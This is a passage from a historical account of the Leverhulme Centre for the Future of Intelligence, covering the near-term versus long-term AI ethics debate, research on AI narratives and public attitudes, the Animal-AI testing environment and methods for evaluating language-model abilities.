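The argument depends mostly on the third step, and the Centre's project on autonomous weapons is a useful test of it. If states agree on a treaty about today's weapons, they may also create inspectors, legal definitions and habits of negotiation that they can use again when AI is more capable. That is a plausible way for present policy to affect a distant outcome. But if advanced AI works very differently, or arrives after the treaty has collapsed, little of this would carry over. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote "could", which justifies some attention but doesn't establish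 how much.

The fifth step is weaker. A forecast helps only if it is reasonably good, and Andrew Ng objected that nobody can yet work productively on such distant problems. A researcher who studies biased hiring software may also have little use for contingency plans about superintelligence. A forecast of which employers will buy such software in the next five years would help her more, but people who study superintelligence don't necessarily make such forecasts.

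According to the third step, long-term researchers should value present work for its effect on the future. Someone who studies bias because it hurts people now has a different reason for valuing that work, and may not feel that theirs takes it seriously. The conclusion also does not settle the dispute over resources, since a critic can agree that the problems are connected and still object that one side gets too much of the money.

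Seth Baum had already proposed a different solution in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" and argued that their shared interest in AI gave them grounds for reconciliation. He also suggested replacing this division with one based on motive, in which people who develop AI out of intellectual interest would form one faction. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh kept the two existing groups and tried to connect them.

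### Four distinctions in place of one

One reply came partly from inside the Centre. Prunkl and Whittlestone agreed that researchers on the two sides should cooperate, but thought the two categories were part of the problem, because calling for a bridge between two camps assumes that there are two camps. People within each camp hold very different views. One researcher may study current systems because she puts people alive today before future generations, another because he doubts that anyone can predict advanced AI, and a third because she thinks today's problems matter as much as later ones.

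The terms "near-term" and "long-term" were also easy to use inconsistently. A 2017 career guide by Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by date, as those society faces today, but long-term issues by technology, as those that arise mostly when AI is far more advanced. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh described long-term concerns as ones "that are less certain", which combines when the concerns arise with how much is known about them.

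Prunkl and Whittlestone replace the usual distinction between near-term and long-term concerns with four: capabilities, impacts, certainty and extremity. The first two are things that "long-term" might mean, while the last two are reasons for choosing a problem. The question of whether states should ban autonomous weapons shows why it is useful to separate them. Prunkl and Whittlestone mention such weapons among the usual examples of a near-term issue, but the question does not sit at the near end of every scale. The placements below are illustrative and not theirs.

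| Dimension | Where the question falls | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Near the current end | Programs can already recognise faces and navigate, as Brundage and colleagues pointed out in 2018 |
| Impacts | From immediate to distant | People could die in present wars, and a ban could influence for decades what states let machines decide |
| Certainty | In the middle | The weapons are concrete, but the effect of a ban on rival states is hard to predict |
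| Extremity | From moderate to very high | One error may kill a few people, while very fast weapons could let a conflict spiral out of control |

A slightly different question about autonomous weapons, whether a particular drone can recognise a surrendering soldier, belongs near the "near-term" end of all four scales. It concerns current technology and immediate harm, engineers could test it, and the harm from any single error would be limited. This is a good reason to classify research questions one at a time and to be wary of labels for whole topics or centres, including those in the table of the Centre's first projects.

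The scheme clarifies the main step in the bridging argument without weakening it, because the claim that present choices affect distant outcomes concerns both current capabilities and long-term impacts. Prunkl and Whittlestone said most of their own research was in that area, which they thought others had neglected. They disagreed with Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh mainly about how to describe the field.

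Their scheme has limits, some of which they acknowledged. The four scales are not independent, since looking for the largest harms usually means accepting more speculation. Placing a question on the scales can also require answering it. For instance, nobody can say how extreme the risk from advanced AI is without taking a side in the argument the scheme is meant to clarify. Two researchers could also agree on every placement and still disagree about which problem deserves a grant.

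The practical advice was for researchers to say which meaning of "long-term" they intended and to state the beliefs behind their priorities. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* later made a more ambitious proposal, recommending more work on the next five to fifteen years. Its case rests on the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people can change a technology's course while it is new but cannot yet foresee its effects, and by the time the effects are clear it is often too late. On this view, work on current harms tends to come after the mistake, as research on racial bias in parole decisions did, and work on human-level AI is too abstract to guide decisions today. Developments five to fifteen years away might be predictable and still open to change, though the last decade of AI gives little reason for confidence in fifteen-year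 predictions.

The dispute continued despite these efforts. In 2021 *Bridging the Gap* borrowed a concept from legal theory, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same policy for different reasons. Sætra and Danaher (2023) wrote in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* that the ethics and regulatory communities were still struggling "to think two thoughts at the same time". They recommended separating the assessment of a particular risk from the politics around it.

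### A roadmap built on conflicts between values

While this argument went on, the Centre's researchers also produced a large work in AI ethics. In 2019 the Nuffield Foundation, a British charity that funds social research, published *Ethical and Societal Implications of Algorithms, Data, and Artificial Intelligence*, a research roadmap by Whittlestone, Rune Nyrup, Anna Alexandrova, Kanta Dihal and Stephen Cave.

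Companies, governments and professional bodies had by then issued many lists of principles for AI, most of which included fairness, privacy and autonomy. The roadmap's complaint was that almost everyone can accept such principles because they are so general, and that they give little help when two of them conflict. Its authors wanted researchers to start from the conflicts, which they called tensions. They put four at the centre:

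- more accurate decisions and predictions against fair and equal treatment;
- more personalised services against solidarity and citizenship;
- better and more efficient services through the use of data against privacy and control over personal information;
- the convenience of automation against people's dignity and self-development.

A hospital that wants to train a program on its patients' records may say that it values both health and privacy, but this does not tell it what to do when the two seem to conflict. The authors distinguished three possibilities. In a true dilemma, the hospital cannot have more of one value without giving up some of the other. In a practical dilemma, it must choose now, but better technology or more money could remove the conflict. In a false dilemma, the hospital has overlooked an existing option that serves both values. The first might call for public debate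 about priorities, the second for investment in new methods, and the third for choosing the overlooked option.

The method makes disagreements more precise, but it does not settle which value should take priority in a true dilemma. It also works best where people can already see both sides of a conflict, so it is better suited to systems in use. On Prunkl and Whittlestone's scales, most of the roadmap concerns current capabilities and fairly well-understood harms, though a loss of solidarity could take decades to appear. At this stage, the same people were working on both near-term and long-term concerns. Cave wrote about an AI race and about fairness within about two years, and Whittlestone worked on the roadmap shortly before she helped to critique the near-term and long-term labels.

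### Advice to government, and what governments wanted

The Centre's clearest influence on British policy was through the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which the government set up in 2018 to advise it on data and AI. The University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence governance, ethics and foresight* claims that the Centre's research "led to the inclusion of AI governance" in the new body's remit. Cora Govett, a deputy director in the government department responsible, supports part of the claim. She credits Cave with "critical help" while her team was establishing the need for the body, and says he "heavily shaped" its early programme of work.

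Govett was in a position to know, and her statement is specific about what Cave did. But the university chose it for a page promoting its research. She does not say that the remit would have omitted AI governance without the Centre, and other people were advising the government at the time. It is safer to conclude that Cave had real influence on the early agenda than that the Centre's research was the reason for the remit.

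The university also reports that the Centre contributed to a parliamentary committee's report on AI and to strategies in the United States and the European Union. The United Nations asked members of the Centre to lead one of four tracks at its AI for Good summit, where they focused on trust in AI.

This kind of demand seems to have favoured near-term work. The first work programme of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, for 2019–20, focused on reviews of online targeting and of bias in algorithmic decisions, both of which concern systems in use. Trust in AI, the subject at the United Nations summit, usually means trust in products that people may soon buy or meet in a public service. This pattern is unsurprising because a new advisory body has to report to ministers within a year or two, and it can investigate an algorithm that a council or a company already uses much more easily than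 a machine that may not exist for decades.

However, the university's examples exaggerate the pattern because they include only successes. If the Centre's researchers also advised officials about long-term risk and the officials did nothing, that advice would not be included.

The timing is evidence against policy demand as the main explanation. The Centre had already listed projects on transparency, democracy and responsible innovation in October 2016, well before the British body existed. Later government requests for advice cannot have caused that choice, although they may have encouraged the Centre to do more of the same. If Govett is right about Cave's role, the government's early interest in AI ethics was itself partly a result of the Centre's advice.

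Officials also had some interest in the future. Prunkl and Whittlestone cite a 2016 White House report that discussed "long-term concerns" about AGI, and the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons dealt with systems that most armies did not yet have. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", many of whose authors came from institutes concerned with existential risk, addressed its first recommendation to policymakers. It was usable for government because it covered only the next five years and attacks that an official could picture. Long-term researchers could reach policymakers in this period, but it helped to present a near-term problem.

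## Research on stories about AI, 2017–2023

The Centre's work on stories began in May 2017 as a joint project with the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. The project grew out of questions raised at the Royal Society's public discussions about machine learning. Stephen Cave, Kanta Dihal and the literary scholar Sarah Dillon worked on it for the Centre. Over the next year the team held four workshops in Cambridge and London for more than 150 people, including AI researchers, anthropologists, journalists and politicians. The Royal Society published their conclusions in late 2018 as *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*.

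The team used both "narrative" and "AI" broadly. Narratives included novels, films, press coverage, advertisements and scientists' predictions, and AI included robots, androids and any other machine that people have imagined as intelligent.

### From a story to a decision

The project's central claim is that stories about intelligent machines affect how people research AI, how the public receives it and how governments regulate it. The team argued that few people understand the science, so most judge AI by the products they have used and the stories they have heard about its future. The team also proposed several ways those stories could have practical effects.

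| What the stories affect | How the effect is supposed to happen |
|---|---|
| Public confidence | Utopian stories raise expectations, developers promise too much, the technology falls short, and people stop trusting it |
| Public debate | Humanoid robots attract attention that biased decisions, privacy and fragile digital infrastructure then do not get |
| Adoption | Groundless fears put people off useful systems |
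| Regulation | Policymakers believe the stories themselves, or respond to them because voters do |
| Research funding | Money follows the fields that are prominent in the stories, at the expense of others |
| The AI workforce | Science fiction influences who becomes a researcher and what they study, and stereotypes may keep others out |

Stories about AI can affect regulation in opposite ways. Excessive hope may persuade a government to leave an industry alone, while excessive fear may lead it to stifle the industry or spend time on unnecessary rules. Both effects are plausible, but a theory that can explain both too much and too little regulation needs to include predictions about which stories will have which effect, and the team did not make any.

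It looked for precedents in the debates over nuclear power, genetically modified crops and climate change, with help from scientists and others who had taken part in them. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the head of the American atomic agency, promised that nuclear power would be "too cheap to meter". Progress was slower than believers in such promises expected, which affected policy and investment, and critics were still citing Strauss decades later. People came to connect genetically modified crops with their worries about corporate power and the legacy of colonialism, and questions about who would benefit strongly influenced how they received the technology. Climate scientists found that words such as "uncertainty" meant different things to different audiences.

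These cases come from the recollections and interpretations of people who were involved, and they concern non-fiction. Strauss was an official making a forecast, so his example is good evidence that an official's promises can damage a technology's reputation, but weak evidence about whether a film can.

### Why the same few stories recur

Most of the 2018 report describes the stories themselves. The team found that English-language portrayals tend to give AI a human body and to be either very hopeful or very frightening. They also come from a narrow range of authors.

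AI in stories often has a human body, for several reasons. People tend to think of themselves as the most intelligent animals, so they picture other intelligent beings in their own image. Imagined machines often do human jobs, as the translator C-3PO does in *Star Wars*. Film and television also need parts that human actors can play. Exceptions include E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops*, in which humanity depends on a vast system with no body.

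The frightening endings have more to do with how stories work and who pays for them. A plot needs conflict, so a perfect world makes a dull story. Studios prefer films that resemble earlier successes, and picture editors short of time use familiar images. In Britain, many illustrated articles on AI safety with the Terminator. The team also argued that the usual portrayals reinforce stereotypes of gender and race, a subject the Centre's researchers later studied in its own right.

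They thought controlling the stories was neither possible nor desirable. They suggested that researchers be more open about uncertainty, that a wider range of people tell stories about AI, and that institutions hold more discussions with the public. They also saw possibilities in other models of intelligence, such as ant colonies, and in the ordinary uses of AI that rarely appear in films.

### Four hopes and the fears that go with them

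The workshops had discussed AI in terms of hopes and fears, and two of the organisers turned this into a classification. Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works and sorted the main ideas in them into four pairs:

- immortality, or the hope of a much longer life, goes with inhumanity, the fear of losing one's identity;
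- ease, or the hope of a life without work, goes with obsolescence, the fear of becoming redundant;
- gratification, or the hope that AI will fulfil people's desires, goes with alienation, the fear that people will no longer need one another;
- dominance, or the hope of power over others, goes with uprising, the fear that AI will turn against its owners.

Control links the hope and the fear in each pair. A man who chooses to replace a failing heart with a machine lives longer, but if he can't stop at the heart, he may lose the self he wanted to preserve. In a lecture for Cambridge's Institute of Continuing Education, Dihal gave a more general reason why the hopes are unstable. An imagined machine needs humanlike qualities to do what people want, and these include enough autonomy to refuse.

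Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", illustrates the scheme in a single story. It begins with ease, as a factory makes artificial workers and its manager looks forward to a world in which nobody has to work. Obsolescence follows when people have nothing left to do and stop having children. Dominance comes next, when governments buy robots as soldiers. Finally, the robots rise up and kill all but one of the humans. The play also fits Dihal's explanation, because a scientist at the factory had earlier made some of the robots more like people.

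The 2018 report mentions *R.U.R.* only as a story of rebellion. The scheme draws attention to the earlier stages, in which people get what they hoped for and suffer from it before any robot disobeys. But this one play fits two of the four pairs, so the categories are better suited to ideas within a story than to whole stories. Any count of the works in each category would depend heavily on the counter's judgement.

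### Asking the public

The scheme describes what writers have imagined. To find out whether the public recognised it, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal surveyed 1,078 people in the United Kingdom online and reported the results in *Scary Robots* (2019). A market research company ran the panel for the BBC, where Kate Coughlan worked. The researchers weighted the answers to represent the national population.

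The researchers then asked the 85 percent of respondents who had heard of AI to describe it to a friend, and 622 did so. About 42 percent of these answers mentioned computers doing something like thinking, learning or deciding, which the researchers considered plausible, and 25 percent mentioned robots. Nearly 8 percent expressed anxiety, although the researchers had not asked about feelings.

Respondents then saw a definition of AI and eight statements in random order, one for each hope and fear. They said whether they had heard each idea before, how they felt about it on a scale from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), and how likely it was to come true. In the table, scores of 1 to 3 count as "concerned" and scores of 8 to 10 count as "excited" or "likely".

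| What the statement said AI might do | Had heard it | Excited | Concerned | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease: do more everyday tasks for us | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% |
| Obsolescence: replace people in jobs, relationships and socialising | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% |
| Immortality: transform medicine so that we live forever | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% |
| Inhumanity: make our bodies more machine than human | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% |
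| Gratification: become the perfect friend | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% |
| Alienation: become better company than people | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% |
| Dominance: strengthen our military with smarter weapons | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% |
| Uprising: let computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% |

Only ease and immortality excited more people than they worried. Gratification and dominance, though intended as hopes, caused more concern than excitement. Cave and colleagues inferred that many respondents had noticed the fear behind the hope. That may be right, but the result for gratification depends on whether one counts people or averages their scores. Its average score was 6, slightly on the excited side of the scale, so most people without strong feelings must have leaned towards approval.

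The researchers also saw some support for the pairs in their finding that people had heard of the two halves about equally often. The figures were close for ease and obsolescence, at 53 and 55 percent, but further apart for dominance and uprising, at 30 and 44 percent. They acknowledged that they had worded two of the fears badly. The statement on obsolescence was meant to be about work, but it also mentioned relationships and socialising, which belonged to alienation.

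The statement on uprising is about computers becoming "more powerful than us" and does not mention rebellion. People could worry about this without expecting robots to attack anyone. That worry is closer to I. J. Good's concern about control than to *The Terminator*, so the 45 percent who were concerned were not necessarily repeating the plot of a film.

About 62 percent of respondents disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. Some said they were too old or lacked the expertise, and others thought that companies and politicians would ignore them.

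### Beyond English-language stories

The scheme of hopes and fears was based on English-language Western portrayals of AI, so it could not show which of those hopes and fears were common elsewhere. Two books extended the research, one through history and the other across countries.

Cave, Dihal and Dillon's *AI Narratives* (2020), a collection of essays by humanities and social science scholars, runs from Homer to contemporary science fiction. It has chapters on medieval legends of talking machines, artificial slaves in the Renaissance, and AI and slavery. One contributor, Gabriel Recchia, had studied more than 100,000 film subtitles and found that control, or the loss of it, was a recurring theme in films about AI.

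Fear of artificial beings is much older than computers. In *The automaton chronicles*, Cave and Dihal (2018) described Talos, a bronze giant in a Greek epic of the third century BC who threw boulders at invaders of Crete.

The comparison across countries was a separate project, Global AI Narratives, which Dihal directed from 2018 to 2022. It held a workshop in Tokyo in September 2018 in partnership with Waseda University, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Global AI Narratives (CFI, University of Cambridge)*. The project planned ten workshops outside the United Kingdom and North America, each bringing together scholars, artists, writers and AI researchers from one region. The reasoning, according to the same source, was that public perceptions will affect how countries develop and regulate AI, but most of the world's ideas about intelligent machines were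 missing from the international debate.

The project's first important comparison was with Japan. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) contrasted the Terminator with Doraemon, a plump robot cat, and raised the question of why Japanese fiction more often presents intelligent machines as friends or tools. Japanese robots usually have bodies too, so a body is not enough to make a machine frightening. Cave and colleagues pointed out that people in Japan and South Korea were much more positive about AI as a friend, so the low enthusiasm for the "perfect friend" in the British survey may not be typical.

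However, the contrast is not entirely fair, because Doraemon is a children's character and the Terminator is a killer in films for adults. A better test would compare stories of the same kind, and British and American children's stories also have plenty of friendly robots.

Cave and Dihal edited the project's main book, *Imagining AI* (2023). Its contributors examine how local traditions, digital technology and mainstream Western stories affect one another, using sources that range from ancient philosophy to government policy. Subjects include what the publisher calls "digital neo-colonialism" and the differences between Chinese and American visions of AI. Besides describing national attitudes, the book treats Western stories as something other countries import, adapt and sometimes resist.

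Comparing countries could also, in principle, test the central claim that stories influence policy. If they do, countries whose stories feature friendlier robots should adopt or regulate AI differently. But Japan and Britain also differ in industry, labour markets, law and much else, so a difference in policy would not by itself show that stories were the cause.

### Whether stories change what people do

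There is strong evidence that stories about AI are widespread. Cave and Dihal found the same ideas across 300 works, and every statement in the British survey was familiar to at least 13 percent of respondents. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) also described the dominant stories as divided between threats and short-sighted faith in technical solutions. However, these studies do not show that a story changed a decision.

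The survey contains some mild evidence against a simple media effect. British tabloids often put pictures of the Terminator beside news about AI, so Cave and colleagues expected people with lower incomes and less education to know the idea of an AI uprising well. In fact, fewer of them had heard of it than better-off respondents (39 percent against 47 percent). Social class is only a rough guide to which newspaper someone reads, so the result does not rule out an effect. Only 14 respondents mentioned fiction when they described AI, with six naming Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* and two naming *The Terminator*. People may forget where an idea came from, and the researchers considered this number too small to support a conclusion.

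The most direct evidence about decisions comes from AI researchers. Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard, in *What AI researchers read*, interviewed 20 of them in the United Kingdom about the books they read for pleasure. The interviews suggested that literature plays a part in six areas:

- what researchers study;
- their choice of career;
- how they form a community;
- how they explain their work;
- how they think about ethics;
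- how they imagine technology and society developing.

A novel leading someone into AI is the kind of effect the Centre's researchers had in mind. But the pilot study had a small sample and relied on people's accounts of their own motives. Someone who already liked computers may have started reading science fiction for that reason and later remembered the books as the cause.

Other evidence is more anecdotal. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Dihal noted that a 100-page report by the US Navy had referred to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which she called "a storytelling device". The reference shows that people who advise on weapons knew of the laws, but not that the laws affected the navy's decisions. In the same article Beth Singler, who also worked on the project, said that the dominance of stories by and for young white men "directly influences" AI researchers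 and their work. The interviews make some influence likely, but they don't justify such a confident claim.

*Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI* (2023), which cites Cave and Dihal, comes closer to testing cause and effect. It reported an experiment in which giving people certain beliefs about an AI system could make it seem more trustworthy, empathetic and effective. This finding about users' impressions of one system is far from showing that what people hear about AI affects a government's decisions about an industry.

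The Centre's researchers had anticipated much of this objection. In the 2018 report they described the systematic study of AI narratives as an emerging field and called for a large survey of science fiction's influence on AI researchers, detailed case studies of particular stories and better analysis of press coverage. Their broader answer was that the stories act together as an "ecosystem". On this view, it is a mistake to look for a single film that changed a law, because people absorb their expectations from many sources over many years.

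This is a reasonable reply, but it makes the claim harder to test. It also fits poorly with the same report, which stated as fact that both fictional and non-fictional narratives "have real-world effects". The broad definition of narrative, which includes a scientist's promise to a funder, helps to explain this confidence. Few people doubt that such promises influence funding, but the evidence that novels and films have real-world effects is much weaker.

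### Uprising as a subject of study

Many people had heard of the Centre because Hawking's warnings at its launch raised the fear that machines will rebel. The narratives researchers asked why people have this fear and why it takes the forms it does. Part of their answer was that fiction needs conflict, and another part was historical. Colonisers and other ruling groups had claimed that their superior intelligence gave them the right to rule, which gave them reason to fear being ruled by something more intelligent. The 2018 report suggested that the fear of a more intelligent machine might reflect this history.

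This research does not establish whether advanced AI is dangerous. A fear can have an unflattering origin and still be correct. People told frightening stories about plague long before anyone understood infection, and plague was dangerous. The argument for long-term risk is about losing control of a very capable system, which need not have a body or hate its makers. Someone could think *The Terminator* is a bad guide to AI and still take that argument seriously. Stuart Russell, who led the Centre's work on value alignment at Berkeley, spoke at one of the workshops.

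The researchers were not always neutral. In 2018 they wrote of "false fears" and of "implausible AI" that could distract people from present problems, and said humanlike AI might be decades or centuries away, if it was possible at all. These are claims about technology, which a study of fiction cannot establish. Cave and colleagues were more careful in the survey paper, noting that experts disagreed widely about AI's potential and that what counts as an extreme view depends on one's standpoint.

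In the Cambridge Alumni Magazine's *Always on my mind*, Cave questioned the singularity, the supposed moment when computers become more intelligent than people. He argued that intelligence does not fall on a single scale and that computers already do better than people at many things. He also thought people tend to credit machines with agency they lack. Yet he had warned with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh about a race to build powerful AI, so he evidently did not take doubts about the singularity to mean that advanced AI was safe.

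According to the 2018 report, participants in the nuclear workshop thought frightening stories had helped make engineers take safety seriously from an early stage. If so, a story that exaggerates a danger can still lead people to handle the technology better.

### Who paid for the research

The core grant started this work and other funders helped to extend it.

| Work | Funding |
|---|---|
| Workshops and the 2018 report | The core grant funded Cave, Dihal and Dillon; a Templeton World Charity Foundation grant to another Cambridge institute funded Singler |
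| The four hopes and fears | The core grant |
| The British survey | The core grant funded Cave and Dihal; the survey company worked for the BBC |
| Global AI Narratives, including *Imagining AI* | Templeton World Charity Foundation, DeepMind and the Trust |

The Templeton World Charity Foundation awarded $229,960 for work between December 2018 and July 2021, according to its *Global AI Narratives*. *AI narratives*, an entry in REF 2021, the national assessment of British university research, lists £175,000 from DeepMind and smaller sums from the Royal Society, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the accounting firm PwC and others. The nine sums total about £500,000, of which Templeton and DeepMind provided roughly 70 percent. The total was modest compared with the core grant.

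DeepMind had an interest in the subject because AI companies benefit when the public trusts AI. In announcing the 2018 report, the Royal Society also presented more varied stories as a way to "secure public confidence" in the technology, an aim in some tension with asking openly whether people are right to be afraid. There is no sign that DeepMind influenced the findings, and the team had listed corporate control of AI as a widespread public fear before the main international phase began.

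The research became the basis of a Centre programme called AI: Narratives and Justice, which Dillon was directing by November 2018. At an early stage, the Centre described the programme as having two active projects, both on narratives, and three more in development, on gender, decolonising AI and the history of AI.

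## Comparing machine, animal and human intelligence, 2016–2026

The Centre's Kinds of Intelligence programme, which grew out of one of the first projects in 2016, studies machines alongside animals and people to avoid assuming that intelligent machines would think like humans. That assumption is as easy to make as picturing such machines in human form, which the narratives researchers found people tend to do. The programme aims to map the "space of possible intelligences", whether biological, artificial or a mixture of the two, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Kinds of intelligence*.

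Studying animals helps researchers notice when a definition of intelligence fits only people, because animals solve problems with very different brains and senses. Psychologists also have a century of experience testing subjects that cannot explain what they are doing. Comparing animals with machines can help the study of animals too. A researcher can write a program that behaves like a crow and change it to see which parts matter, but cannot rebuild a crow's brain in the same way.

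The philosopher of science Marta Halina led the original project. Other members included the psychologist Lucy Cheke, Murray Shanahan at Imperial and José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist from Valencia who had written a book on measuring natural and artificial intelligence. The Centre expected that a better account of general intelligence would improve predictions of AGI and assessments of its benefits and risks. Other researchers at the Centre have criticised the concept of intelligence, but those in this programme keep the concept and divide it into separate abilities.

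### Testing an ability instead of a task

Most tests of AI measure how well a system does a particular task, such as playing chess. A test of an ability instead measures something the system could use in many tasks, such as remembering where it has been. But a system can often do well on a task without the ability that people assume the task requires.

Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019), in *The Animal-AI Environment*, took their approach from animal psychology. A good experiment requires only the ability under study and basic skills the animal already has, and it leaves no other way to succeed. For example, experimenters test a rat's spatial memory by putting food in a maze with eight arms. A rat that keeps returning to arms it has already emptied shows little memory. But a rat that goes straight to the food may be smelling it, so the experimenters must control for smell before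 they can draw any conclusion.

Beyret and colleagues showed why this matters for AI by training two programs to find food in a simulated arena. One trained on mazes with a two-by-two layout and then solved 99 percent of new mazes of the same kind. It solved 78 percent of three-by-three mazes, 55 percent of irregular ones and 41 percent of circular ones. The other program trained among randomly placed walls, with no mazes. Its success rates on the same four types were 64, 70, 53 and 39 percent.

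The score of 99 percent was therefore a poor guide to whether the first program could navigate mazes in general. The experiment is weaker evidence that the broader training helped. The second program's results fell less from one type of maze to the next, as Beyret and colleagues pointed out, but it did slightly worse than the first program even on circular mazes.

### Finding food behind a wall

The arena in these experiments is part of the Animal-AI Environment, a video game that works as a virtual animal laboratory. The player is a ball that can roll forwards or backwards and turn inside a fenced square, where green balls represent food. A program playing the game receives the player's speed and the picture from its camera.

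One test, which Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023), in *The Animal-AI Environment*, describe for a later version of the game, is about object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when they are out of sight. It works as follows:

1. The program starts in view of a blue wall and cannot move.
2. A green ball falls from above and disappears behind the wall.
3. The program can now move, but its camera no longer shows any food.
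4. It has to go around the wall to reach the ball, and it loses a little of its reward with every moment that passes.

A program could learn from food in plain view to steer towards anything green, and do well on many tasks without keeping track of objects. That shortcut doesn't work in this test, because no green is visible by the time the program can move.

A single success would still prove little, because a program that always looks behind walls would also find the ball. An experimenter could check for this by varying which of two walls hides the ball. A failure is also hard to interpret if the program cannot steer around obstacles, so the program needs to pass simpler tests first. Voudouris and colleagues report that the environment has more than 12,000 tasks on object permanence alone, which makes such checks much easier to run than they would be with parrots or chimpanzees. Passing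 them all would not show how a program keeps track of the ball, and psychologists still disagree about how infants and animals do it.

### The Animal-AI Olympics

In 2019 the team invited other researchers to enter programs in a competition, the Animal-AI Olympics. The organisers prepared 300 tests in ten categories and kept them secret so that nobody could train a program on them. Entrants could otherwise train their programs however they liked.

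At the halfway point the best program scored about 40 percent. People scored close to 100 percent. Beyret and colleagues thought that nematode worms could solve some of the easiest tests. Only animals such as crows and chimpanzees had passed the hardest ones. The top four entries all used reinforcement learning. They did best at finding their way and choosing between rewards, and worst at planning and keeping track of things they could not see.

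Researchers later compared the programs with children. *Articulated Animal AI* (2024), a paper about a similar environment, calls the competition's results "disappointing" and reports that even the best AI did significantly worse than a child in seven of the ten categories.

| Category | What the tests require | Best AI compared with a child |
|---|---|---|
| Food retrieval | Reach food with nothing in the way | Not significantly worse |
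| Preferences | Choose the more rewarding option | Worse |
| Obstacles | Explore and get around objects | Worse |
| Avoidance | Keep away from harmful areas | Worse |
| Spatial reasoning | Use simple physics and remember places | Worse |
| Robustness | Solve a familiar problem that looks different | Worse |
| Internal models | Remember the layout when the lights go out | Not significantly worse |
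| Object permanence | Keep track of hidden objects | Worse |
| Numerosity | Compare sets of rewards | Not significantly worse |
| Causal reasoning | Plan ahead and foresee consequences | Worse |

The result for internal models is surprising, since remembering a room in the dark seems harder than avoiding a harmful area. But most tests in that category were simple, and in some the lights only flickered or went off after a while. A program that kept going in the same direction might have passed several of them. Equal scores would then not show equal ability, which is the problem the environment was supposed to solve.

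These results are for game-playing programs from around 2019 and are now out of date. Voudouris and colleagues later tested a stronger learning program, Dreamer-v3, on the full set of 900 tasks that had replaced the original 300. Other researchers ran language models that can process images in the same arena. The environment had become a research tool with thousands of ready-made experiments. The animal the player controls could now look like a hedgehog, a panda or a pig, partly to appeal to children.

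### One percentage and what it hides

By the early 2020s, the programme's researchers were turning to the evaluation of AI, particularly language models. Developers usually report a language model's score on a benchmark, a standard set of questions, as a single percentage. In "Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI", published in *Science* in 2023, Ryan Burnell, Hernández-Orallo and others argued that overall scores, together with a lack of access to the detailed results, limit what anyone can learn about a system.

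For example, the language model DeepSeek-R1 later scored 79.8 percent on a well-known set of mathematics problems. This score is of very little use in predicting whether the model will solve a particular new problem, because it does not distinguish between easy problems and hard ones. It is also a poor guide to how the model will do on a different set of mathematics problems.

In 2024 Lexin Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues published a paper in *Nature* whose title gives its main finding, "Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable". Larger models usually get higher scores, but reliability also depends on whether people can tell where a model will fail. A model that solves very hard mathematics problems but gets basic arithmetic wrong is difficult to rely on, even if its average score is high.

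### Scoring demands and abilities

The programme's most ambitious answer to this problem is *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), which began as a preprint and appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. It puts questions and models on the same 18 scales, so that a model can be compared directly with a question. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two measure how unusual a question is and how long it would take a person.

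Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. A written guide describes every level and gives three examples. If Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, the question of where Sally will look for it could rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The method has three main steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, uses the guide to rate every question on all 18 scales.
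2. The model under test answers the questions. For each scale, the researchers select the questions on which no other demand is higher and plot how often the model succeeds at each level.
3. They fit a curve to those results. The model's ability is the level of demand at which it has a 50 percent chance of success.

The curve is logistic. If *a* is the ability, *d* the demand and *s* the steepness, the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(*s*(*d* − *a*))). When the demand equals the ability, the exponent is zero and the chance is one half.

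As a made-up example, suppose a model has an ability of 4 in logical reasoning and 2 in natural science, and both curves have a steepness of 1.5. The highest demand of each question then gives a rough estimate of the model's chance of answering it correctly.

| Invented question | Logic demand | Science demand | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A seating puzzle | 3 | 0 | 82% |
| A harder seating puzzle | 4 | 0 | 50% |
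| A rare chemical reaction | 1 | 4 | 5% |

The table both predicts and explains the model's likely failure on the chemistry question. The model reasons well enough to answer it but does not know enough science. The table also shows why percentages mislead, since the same model would score about 82 percent on a test of the easier puzzles and 50 percent on a test of the harder ones. Zhou and colleagues give a real example in Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, which answered 62 percent of the selected natural science questions correctly and had an ability of 4.3. Adding many more of the hardest questions would lower its score to below 40 percent but leave its ability unchanged.

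### How well the predictions work

Zhou and colleagues applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks and tested 15 language models. To predict a model's performance, they used a random forest, a program that combines many decision trees and is more flexible than the curve. They trained it on one model's successes and failures, using each question's 18 demand ratings and a measure of how hard the answer was to guess. It then estimated that model's chance of success on questions not used to train the forest.

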